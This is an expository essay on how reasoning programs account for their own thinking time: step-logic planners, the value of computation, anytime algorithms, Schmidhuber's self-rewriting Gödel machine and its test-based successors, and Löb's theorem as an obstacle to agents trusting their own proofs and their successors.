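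| 41 | The final pull | 2 | 43 |

Dudley pulls Nell clear at step 42. From step 5 onwards the total stays at 43, because the remaining plan gets one step shorter with each step that passes. If Dudley had stopped to think about something else before running, Now would have advanced while the estimate stayed at 38. He could have lost seven steps this way, but an eighth would have brought the total to 51, and the program would have frozen the plan.

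The early estimates are much too low because they cover only the actions that the program has already identified. If the train had been due at step 40, the program would have judged this plan feasible until step 4 and found at step 5 that it was not. It would have lost little time, because it makes a rough check at every step and never stops for a long analysis. But the method works well only if the program identifies the most time-consuming actions early. If it didn't identify the longest action until step 30, the plan would look feasible until then.

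### What the planner solved and what it left out

Nirkhe and colleagues implemented the planner in Prolog. The planner also handled a version of the problem in which Dudley may need a knife from his house to cut the ropes. It formed one plan in which he picks up the knife and then runs, and another in which he runs first. In the second plan he would have to go back home for the knife, which would undo the run, so the program froze that plan at step 7.

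They did not implement a third version, in which Dudley telephones the train driver. Dudley would need 5 steps to reach a neighbour's house, 5 to get a connection and 5 to give the warning, and would then have to rely on the driver to stop the train.

When several plans are feasible, the program is meant to work on them in turn. Once the current step plus all their estimates exceeds the deadline, Dudley no longer has time to try them all, so the program drops the plan with the largest estimate. In an illustration of this rule, Dudley gives up the run and goes to the telephone. Nirkhe and colleagues recognised that the plan with the largest estimate might also be the most fully worked out. In the simple rescue, for example, the estimate for the run rose from 9 to 38 in one step, when the program counted the paces. The rule could therefore drop a good plan and keep one whose estimate does not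 yet include all the time it needs.

The working estimate also leaves out the time the program will later spend choosing between plans or repairing them. Nirkhe and colleagues left this out deliberately, because including it would require the program to estimate how long its estimating would take, and so on. The program counts this time only as it passes. They conceded that the estimates would be too low for a problem that required much thought before the program could identify any physical action to take.

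The first version of the planner could also apply any number of rules in a single step, which no real machine can do. Nirkhe and colleagues therefore proposed a small short-term memory and a limit on the amount of inference per step. They proved that a reasoner whose short-term memory holds only two beliefs can eventually reach every conclusion that an unlimited reasoner reaches. But the proof excludes the rule that updates Now, and the conclusions may come many steps later, so the proof doesn't show that the reasoner can meet a deadline.

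They also left open how long a step of thought takes compared with a physical action. Dudley spends six steps planning before he runs. If each of those steps took as long as three paces, he would free Nell after 54 paces' worth of time. The program's counter would show only 42 at that point, but the train would already have arrived.

### The value of a computation

Dudley's planner can check whether a plan still fits before the deadline, but it can't calculate whether more thought would be worth the time. Researchers in decision theory had already asked that question. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to use this method to control the search for chess moves. He later used the term "Type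 II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general version and used it to control search in the board game Othello.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition. The value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that one can expect from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. For a single computation followed by action, this becomes:

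value of the computation = expected improvement to the decision − cost of the delay

A program should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

Suppose one more minute of thought has a 40% chance of improving a plan by 20 units, and each minute of delay reduces the plan's value by 5. The expected improvement is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the net value of thinking is 8 − 5 = 3 and the program should think. But if the program's clock counts two minutes as one, the same thought still brings an expected improvement of 8, while the delay reduces the plan's value by 10. The net value is then −2, so the program should have acted at once.

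The break-even point is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 minutes. If the thought takes less than that, the program makes the right decision despite its faulty clock. Overestimating the time can make a program stop too soon. With a 20% chance of improvement, a thought that the program expects to take a minute appears to be worth 4 − 5 = −1, but if it takes only 30 seconds, it is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

When a deadline is fixed, each minute of delay no longer does the same harm. At step 5, the planner estimates that Dudley can lose seven steps safely, but that losing an eighth may kill Nell. A small clock error is harmless if it uses up only spare time, but a slightly larger one ruins the whole plan.

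Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations an optimal program performs cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the value each computation uses up. If knowing all the facts would improve the decision by 20 units on average, and each computation uses up 5 units, an optimal program performs at most four computations on average.

A program may spend more time on a decision than the decision was worth, even if each choice to continue was correct. Suppose it must choose between two options. One succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program runs simulations of the second option to find out which. If successes and failures keep balancing out, it keeps returning to its initial uncertainty. The time already spent can't be recovered, so if a simulation was worth running at the start,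 another is worth running now.

Dudley has never rescued anyone, so he lacks the probabilities and values this approach requires. Nirkhe and colleagues therefore considered it suitable for better-informed problems than his. They also objected that such methods usually leave out the time spent on the metalevel calculation itself. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, for example, had argued that this time would be negligible in the cases they studied, but it is not always negligible. In the example above, the extra minute of thought has a value of 3, and a delay of 36 seconds reduces the value by 3. If the program takes 36 seconds to work out that it should continue, it gains nothing by continuing.

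### Deciding how long to decide

A program could try to avoid this waste by first deciding whether the calculation is worth making, but that decision takes time too. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* sets out this regress as a series of problems. In Dudley's case, D0 is the choice between running and telephoning. D1 adds the choice of how to deliberate about D0, D2 adds the choice of how to select a method of deliberation, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that each new level is supposed to limit the resources used by the level below but also uses resources itself.

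Some theorists have tried to solve the whole series at once, either by finding a limit that the problems approach as the levels increase or by showing that, beyond some level, rational deliberation always leads to the same action. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that higher levels quickly require more computation to solve and soon add little, so a limited reasoner does not face a problem that includes them all. It also cites a result in which a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same action whatever the world is like, which would make deliberating pointless.

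Even one level of reasoning about reasoning can be computationally hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves this for three basic problems, including how to divide a limited amount of thinking time among several tasks.

Nirkhe and colleagues held that their planner avoids the regress because its clock keeps advancing, whichever level the program is working on. This solves the problem of accounting for planning time, since the program needs no second clock for its metalevel reasoning. But the planner must still choose whether to spend the next step on the rescue or on comparing plans, and it does so by fixed rules, such as checking every plan at every step. Perlis and colleagues made a more modest claim in 1991, writing that planning has to be cut off somewhere and that anyone who really needs to plan to plan to plan will be in trouble if the deadline is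 tight.

Designers can choose such rules by doing the time-consuming analysis in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses the term "bounded optimality" for a program that does as well as any program could on a particular machine and range of tasks. The program never has to calculate how long to deliberate, so the regress does not start. However, the designer must know what tasks the program will be given, and a rule that suits most of them may be wrong for an unusual one.

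A more flexible method is to look only one computation ahead. The program checks whether doing one more computation and then acting immediately would be better than acting now. This check takes little computation, but it often makes the program stop too early, because it may take several computations to change a decision. Suppose each minute of thought subtracts 5 units from the value of the result. The first minute cannot improve the plan, but a second would then have an 80% chance of improving it by 20 units. The two minutes together are worth 16 − 10 = 6 units, but a program that looks one minute ahead calculates only a loss of 5 and stops. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this method recommends another computation, an optimal program would also continue, so the method errs only by stopping too early, provided the probabilities and the values subtracted for time are correct.

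### Performance profiles

Programs can also use records of how their algorithms have performed. This works best with an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. For example, one might find a delivery route quickly and then keep shortening it. An anytime algorithm's performance profile is a table that gives the probability of each level of quality after each amount of running time. Designers compile the table by running the algorithm on many problems.

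A program can use the profile to choose a running time before it starts if progress is predictable, but it does better to check its results along the way if progress varies. For this reason, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses a profile that gives the probability of further improvement, given the quality reached so far.

With such a profile, looking one time step ahead is sometimes the optimal way to decide whether to keep planning. Hansen and Zilberstein proved this for cases where the calculation takes negligible time and where continuing, once it stops being worthwhile, never becomes worthwhile again. The second condition holds if improvements get smaller as quality rises and the loss from each further minute of delay never shrinks.

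For other cases, they used dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible moment and works backwards. For each combination of time and quality, it compares the value of stopping with the expected value of continuing, assuming that all later decisions are optimal. Designers can compute the resulting table of decisions before the program runs, so the program only has to look up the decision for its current time and quality.

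### The cost of checking progress

Checking also takes time, because the program may have to work out how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein gave each check a penalty, C. Their method chooses how long to run the algorithm next and whether to check at the end of that period or stop and act.

Suppose an algorithm can run for at most two minutes, and each minute costs 5. In each minute, it has a 50% chance of finding an improvement worth 20, and there is only one such improvement to find. The program has three options:

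- Run for one minute and act. The expected value is 10 − 5 = 5.
- Run for two minutes without checking. The chance of success is 75%, so the expected value is 15 − 10 = 5.
- Run for one minute, check, and continue only if the algorithm has found nothing. Half the time the program stops with 20 − 5 = 15. Otherwise it runs for another minute, and the expected result is 10 − 10 = 0. The average is 7.5, minus C.

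Checking is therefore worthwhile if C, the amount it subtracts from the value the program gets, is less than 2.5. If C is 1, the program gets 6.5 by checking, but if C is 3, it gets only 4.5 and would do better not to check.

The program may also be unable to measure how good its answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The shortest tour might have a length of 100 for one set and 250 for another, so a program that has found a tour of length 260 cannot determine from that length alone whether the tour is nearly optimal or more than twice as long as necessary. For some problems, the program can at least calculate a limit on how far its answer is from the best one.

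A performance profile depends on the machine as well as the algorithm. If designers compile it on one computer and the program runs on another half as fast, an improvement the profile predicts after one minute will take two. This is the same error that turned a gain of 3 into a loss of 2. To correct it, the program needs accurate information about the speed of its hardware.

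## The Gödel machine, a program with axioms about its own hardware

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that starts with such information, in the form of axioms about the computer it runs on. The program may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, described the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

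The machine runs two programs, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver works on the task, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing program. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all the software, including itself.

### What the axioms describe

The machine runs in cycles, and its hardware adds one to a clock in each cycle. Its memory is a long string of bits. The axioms cover:

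- how each instruction changes the memory from one cycle to the next;
- what the memory contained at cycle 1, including all the software;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, with probabilities where the designer is uncertain;
- what each instruction costs and which inputs count as rewards;
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life;
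- arithmetic, probability and operations on strings.

One of Schmidhuber's example axioms describes the instruction pointer, which is stored in bits 1 to 64 and holds the address of the next instruction. If the pointer is n and bit 65 is 0, meaning that no jump is due, then one cycle later the pointer is n + 1. The axiom excludes the case where the number gets too large for 64 bits. By chaining such axioms, the machine can prove what its memory will contain many cycles later.

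Software that includes axioms about itself is no more circular than a program that prints its own full text. Schmidhuber's machine stores a way to reconstruct its initial memory and uses it to produce axioms on request, such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010 at cycle 1". These axioms stay true after the machine rewrites its own code, because they describe only cycle 1.

### Six instructions for building a proof

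The proof searcher tries out programs called proof techniques. These can read any part of memory, but they can build a proof and propose a rewrite only through six special instructions:

1. **get-axiom** adds an axiom to the current proof.
2. **apply-rule** applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result. If the rule does not fit them, the machine abandons the proof technique.
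3. **delete-theorem** removes a theorem to free memory.
4. **set-switchprog** proposes a new program, called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.
5. **check** tests whether the latest theorem justifies running switchprog and, if it does, arranges the switch.
6. **state2theorem** turns the present contents of part of memory into a theorem.

As in an LCF-style prover, a badly written proof technique can waste time but cannot add a theorem that does not follow. The unusual instruction is state2theorem, which adds a fact the machine has observed rather than derived.

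### Turning memory into a theorem

In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem on bits 6 to 9 at cycle 7,770,000. The instruction adds the theorem that these bits were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. It uses the 5,555 cycles in between to check that it can read the bits safely and to read the clock, which keeps advancing.

The machine accepts this theorem without deriving it from the axioms, because the computation has already shown it to be true. It can therefore reason about inputs that no axiom predicted. It can also run a program to find its output, which is sometimes faster than proving what the output will be. As in step logic, the theorem stays true after the bits change because it includes a date.

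Some parts of memory change while the machine reads them. Suppose a four-digit counter moves from 0999 to 1000 during a reading. If the machine copies the first two digits before the change and the last two after it, it gets 0900, a value the counter never held. The instruction pointer changes many times while any routine reads it, and the routine's own temporary variables change too.

To avoid false theorems, state2theorem first checks whether the rest of its own code might change the requested bits. If so, it adds no theorem. Schmidhuber suggested that the hardware could also copy fast-changing variables into a reserved area at regular intervals, so that the machine could at least prove what they had been recently. The machine can sometimes deduce a value it cannot read, for instance by analysing the code that was running to work out where the instruction pointer was at a given cycle. Other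 values may be impossible to read or deduce, a limit that Schmidhuber compared to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

The machine therefore has correct but incomplete knowledge of its present state, provided the designer wrote the check correctly. A mistake in the check would let false observations enter the proofs as theorems, the same effect as faulty attached code in FOL.

### When the machine may switch

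The proof searcher is looking for a target theorem, which has this form:

utility at time t₁ if switchbit = 1 > utility at time t₁ if switchbit = 0

Switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its current software, which includes the search for other rewrites.

The time t₁ must be far enough ahead for the machine to finish the proof and act on it. When check finds a target theorem, it tests whether it can still set switchbit before t₁. If it can, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Otherwise, the search continues.

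The comparison accounts for the time spent on the proof because both sides include only the rewards still available at t₁. A longer proof leaves the machine less time to benefit from the rewrite. Further searching would also take time, which reduces the value of not switching. Dudley's planner left such future delays out of its estimates.

Suppose a machine has a life of 1,000,000 cycles and earns 1 unit every 100 cycles. At t₁ = 500,000 it could switch to a program that earns twice as much, but installing it takes 10,000 cycles in which the machine earns nothing. Over the rest of its life, the machine earns 9,800 units if it switches and 5,000 if it never rewrites itself.

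Now suppose the present searcher would, at cycle 600,000, find a program three times as good as the original, with the same installation time. Waiting for it yields 1,000 + 11,700 = 12,700 units. If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, switching still yields only 9,800, so the target theorem is false. If the rewrite keeps the searcher and also finds the better program at cycle 600,000, switching yields 1,800 + 11,700 = 13,500, so the theorem is true.

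The machine only has to prove which of such totals is larger, without calculating them exactly. Schmidhuber imagined an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and choose the details of the route later.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, running switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the value of not switching already accounts for every program the searcher might find later.

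The machine rewrites itself only if the change is beneficial given all the later rewrites it leads to. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under its present function. It therefore cannot switch to a function that gives enormous rewards for accomplishing nothing.

Despite the term "globally optimal", the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the new program will be the best one possible for the task.

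Consistency is also too weak an assumption if the conclusion is to hold for a physical computer, because the relevant axioms have to be true. Suppose the axioms state that a multiplication takes one cycle, but on the chip it takes ten. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine could prove that a program full of multiplications is faster, install it, and then run more slowly than before.

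Observation could make this worse by contradicting the axioms. If the axioms imply that a calculation finishes at cycle 1,000, but state2theorem records that it was still running at cycle 1,005, the machine could prove every target theorem, including one for a program that erases the machine's memory. Unlike step logic, the design has no rule for recovering from contradictions.

Schmidhuber recognised that all physical hardware makes errors, and thought it might be most realistic to describe the hardware with probabilities. An unexpected observation could then be unlikely under the axioms rather than impossible, so it need not contradict them. But the machine's theorems would hold only with some probability, and the probabilities themselves could be wrong.

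### Improvements it cannot prove, and proofs it cannot find

By Gödel's theorem, some true statements cannot be proved from the machine's axioms, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replied that people could not do much about such improvements either. His reply is less convincing for practical software, because programmers often adopt a change after testing it, without proving that it is useful.

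Some useful rewrites should be easy to justify. If a change makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast without changing its results, the new searcher will find whatever the old one would have found, only sooner. A change to which proofs the searcher will find or accept is harder to justify, because the machine would have to show in advance that it could rely on those proofs, and this runs into the limit on proving one's own soundness.

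Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time, and that share shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. In a language with 10 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long might get a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search may take around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second.

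Schmidhuber proved that this search has an optimal order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, and here the factor is 10²⁰. He criticised earlier methods for similar delays and expected a Gödel machine to reduce its delays by rewriting its searcher, but the machine must use the original, slow searcher to find the first rewrite. He suggested giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms but did not specify which ones.

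### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to implement the design at IDSIA and described three problems with turning the original specification into a program in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). A utility function that adds up rewards over future times was tricky to implement. The target theorem did not make explicit how switchbit was connected to switchprog. It was unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

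Their solution used continuations, which 3-Lisp programs also use to describe the remaining work. The revised target theorem compares a continuation that waits until time t and then runs switchprog with one that carries on as usual. The machine calculates the utility of both with its current reward function, so a rewrite cannot get a higher score by changing that function.

This version also allows a more direct search, in which the machine proposes a rewrite, tries both continuations on a copy of its state, and gives up if it has not settled the comparison by time t. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber considered it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing program, because if the searcher used half the processing time, one could run everything on a computer twice as fast. But a program with a deadline and no faster computer would lose half its processing time.

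The implementation was still unfinished two years later, when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own state. It replaces 3-Lisp's tower with one interpreter and a stack of saved states. On an average desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to start inspecting itself.

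By default, Sleight interrupts a process while a program examines it, so that the process's state stays fixed. It can also let the process resume at once, and a program that examines itself can then see its state change as a result of the examination. Steunebrink pointed out that automated reasoning usually assumes that its data will not change during the reasoning.

Steunebrink considered the self-inspection problem solved, but was still working on how to describe the system's operation within a program running on it. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. Steunebrink was not very optimistic about simply programming a Gödel machine and waiting for it to improve, and was also working on systems that people would supervise and correct as they grew.

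### Successors that test their changes

Later systems kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in July 2025) describes an agent written in Python. A language model reads the agent's code in memory, selects changes and writes the new code while the agent is running. The model can also change the code that controls this process. The agent then measures its performance on sample problems. According to the *Gödel Agent* project page, it keeps improvements and reverses changes that lower the score.

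Yin and colleagues compared a restricted version of the Gödel Agent, which used GPT-3.5, with Meta Agent Search, whose method for designing agents is fixed. On MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, the Gödel Agent scored 64.2% and Meta Agent Search 53.4%. The Gödel Agent's lead was much smaller on the other three benchmarks: 80.9 against 79.4 on DROP (reading comprehension), 70.9% against 69.6% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 34.9% against 34.6% on GPQA (science). With margins of error of about three points on the last two, only the mathematics result shows a clear advantage.

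*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) argued that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how its language model was trained. A better theorem prover alone would not settle this, because the machine would also need axioms about the model's behaviour and the tasks it will face.

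Their system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

After 80 rounds with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to Python software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, since the best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which the system had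 not used to select it.

The archive partly makes up for the lack of proof. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. A Gödel machine could have accepted such a change only by proving its long-term value. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber co-developed, also does not use formal proofs, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this machine guides its search with a measure for whole clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants.

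### The self-knowledge they give up

Yin and colleagues use "self-awareness" to mean that the agent can read its own code and files, but that code does not show how the language model makes its decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise edits the tools and procedures around a model it cannot change. A Gödel machine, by contrast, has axioms for all its initial software, so it can at least try to prove how any part of that software will behave.

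The tested systems learn about their abilities from past scores, which are uncertain. An agent that can solve 40% of a large set of tasks typically scores between 34% and 46% on a random sample of 60. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves show that an agent is safe or will do better outside the tested tasks.

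These systems also do not compare switching with searching further, as the Gödel machine does. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, but the system never calculated whether another round was worth the time. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance and imposed time limits. The system also could not rewrite their rules for choosing agents from the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can edit its own procedure for making modifications. This restores some of the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite itself, but Hyperagents still has no axioms from which to prove that a rewrite will help.

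## Agents that must trust their own proofs

A Gödel machine may replace its proof searcher. The new searcher will also act on proofs, so the machine has to decide whether to trust proofs that have not been found yet. If both versions use the same axioms and rules, the machine is in effect deciding whether to trust itself. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits how far a consistent system can trust its own proofs.

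### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Gödel's numbering covers proofs as well as formulas, so T can express the sentence "A has a proof in T", written □A. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In words, a theory can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. The derivation uses three facts about □:

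- Recording: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Combining: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Positive introspection: T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a diagonal sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then A". Suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by recording.
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by combining.
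4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by combining.
5. □L → □□L, by positive introspection.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, by assumption.
8. □L → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □L, from line 9 by recording.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □A → A is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof in T", which is the usual way to express that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

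T can prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. If T is consistent, there are sentences it cannot prove, and it cannot prove this kind of implication for any of them. T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, though it may still be sound, and people may have good reasons to think so.

Despite the theorem, T can still rely on a proof it can check. For any particular number n and sentence A, T proves "if n encodes a proof of A, then A". If n does encode a proof of A, T can prove A using that proof, and if it doesn't, T can prove that by checking n. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, calls this explicit reflection and credits Gödel with noticing it. The theorem is an obstacle only when T can prove that some proof of A exists but the proof itself is not available.

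Löb's argument also works for any notion of belief with the same three properties, and gives another way to derive a contradiction like the one Perlis found in an extended version of S5. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two weaker logics that avoid such contradictions.

### An agent that wants to build a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. They wanted the design to "tile", so that each agent would approve building another like itself.

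Suppose such an agent controls the gates of a reservoir and considers handing over to a faster successor, which will use the same theory and follow the same rule. The parent must first prove that building the successor is safe. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b is safe).
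3. For every action b, if □(b is safe), then b is safe.
4. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can prove lines 1 and 2 by reading the code. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove line 3 for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. To prove line 3 for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood, which would make the successor's checks pointless.

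A parent that could predict each of its successor's actions and prove them safe one by one could do without line 3, but it would hardly need a faster successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to reason about the successor's actions in general terms. They called this the Vingean principle, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also adopts it.

The difficulty arises even if the agent does not change its code. It will later act on proofs it has not yet found, so it also needs line 3 to approve its own continued operation.

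### Why successors get weaker

The parent can prove line 3 if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the agent can rewrite itself this way only seven times. It then reaches T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite.

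The chain of successors must end even if the first agent's theory contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. That agent can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but once it picks one, say T₁₀₀₀, each later successor must use a lower-numbered theory. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories much further with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The agent also loses some of its mathematical ability with each rewrite. In a puzzle called the hydra battle, Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. For each starting hydra, PA can prove that Hercules wins, but it cannot prove the general statement that he beats every hydra. Adding the principle that whatever PA proves is true makes the general statement provable. A parent with that principle could therefore prove that Hercules always wins, but a successor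 that used only PA could not.

### Too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares examined an agent that is given line 3 as an axiom. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives but is not fully trusted. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid.

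To let an agent approve a successor of the same design, one could give its theory an axiom that whatever the theory proves in the future is true. One can write down such a theory, but the axiom implies that if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since the theory also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory is therefore inconsistent.

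They also showed how this kind of trust leads to bad decisions, using an example that Yudkowsky had called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing and remain unchanged. It reasons:

1. If I do nothing now, I will face the same choice at the next step.
2. I will then either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed even if I do nothing.
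3. If I have such a proof, its conclusion will be true.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I can do nothing now.

The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove line 3 of this argument, so it presses the button at once. Löb's theorem thus stops the agent from making obviously safe changes, but it also stops the agent from putting off its task forever. A remedy has to permit the changes without bringing back the procrastination. In *Procrastination in probabilistic logic* (2014), Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a system that replaced proofs with probabilities. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves without a reason are typically consistent but unsound.

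The same problems affect the Gödel machine. It cannot approve a successor that relies on the same theory, because it cannot prove that the theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares also found a difficulty with its target theorem, which must state that switching is better than not switching. A machine that does not switch will keep acting on its own proofs. If its theory were inconsistent, it might later "prove" that any policy was best, and by luck adopt an excellent one. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching is strictly better.

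This makes even a simple speed-up harder to justify than it appears. A searcher that finds the same proofs in half the time is an improvement only if acting on them sooner is good, which again requires trust in the theory.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is an endless sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of theories. If each trusts the next about everything, the theories are inconsistent. T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

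Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step by adding a condition: Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. T₀ can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, so it cannot move its proofs up a level. The theories are consistent if ZF is. However, T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent, since otherwise it could move its proofs up. The agent can therefore trust its successors, but it also believes something about set theory that is almost certainly false. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes their constructions as clever but nonstandard, and proposes a separate predicate for what an agent may assert.

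Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory trusts the next only about sentences of the form "for every time t, this condition holds", where a program can check the condition for any given t. For example, the condition could be "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the trust does not cover the conclusion that caused the procrastination.

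Fallenstein and Soares extended this method to agents that compare expected rewards, provided that later rewards count for less and their possible total is finite. For any time t, one can then calculate the expected reward up to t and the maximum reward possible after t. This turns a comparison between two infinite futures into a claim about finite times, which has the required form.

Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions uses a single theory with an unknown number, k. Its extra axiom is that if k is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. The axiom holds trivially if k is 0, and one can show by induction that it can hold for any larger k. The designers can therefore suppose that k is as large as they like, but the agent cannot, because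 it cannot even prove that k is greater than 0, and it is unclear what k would mean to it.

### An implementation in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar built a working reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4. They distinguished outer HOL, the logic in which the user works, from inner HOL, a formal copy described within outer HOL. If A's counterpart has a proof in inner HOL, the principle lets the user conclude A in outer HOL.

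The principle relies on two results. A soundness theorem, which HOL4 had already checked, shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar then constructed a model in which each symbol has the same meaning as in outer HOL. Without this model, a true sentence about the inner copy of "successor" might describe some other function. Their software takes a term such as "the successor of x" and produces a theorem that its inner and outer meanings match. The method covers almost all of outer HOL, but the model cannot contain a copy of the collection of sets from which they built it.

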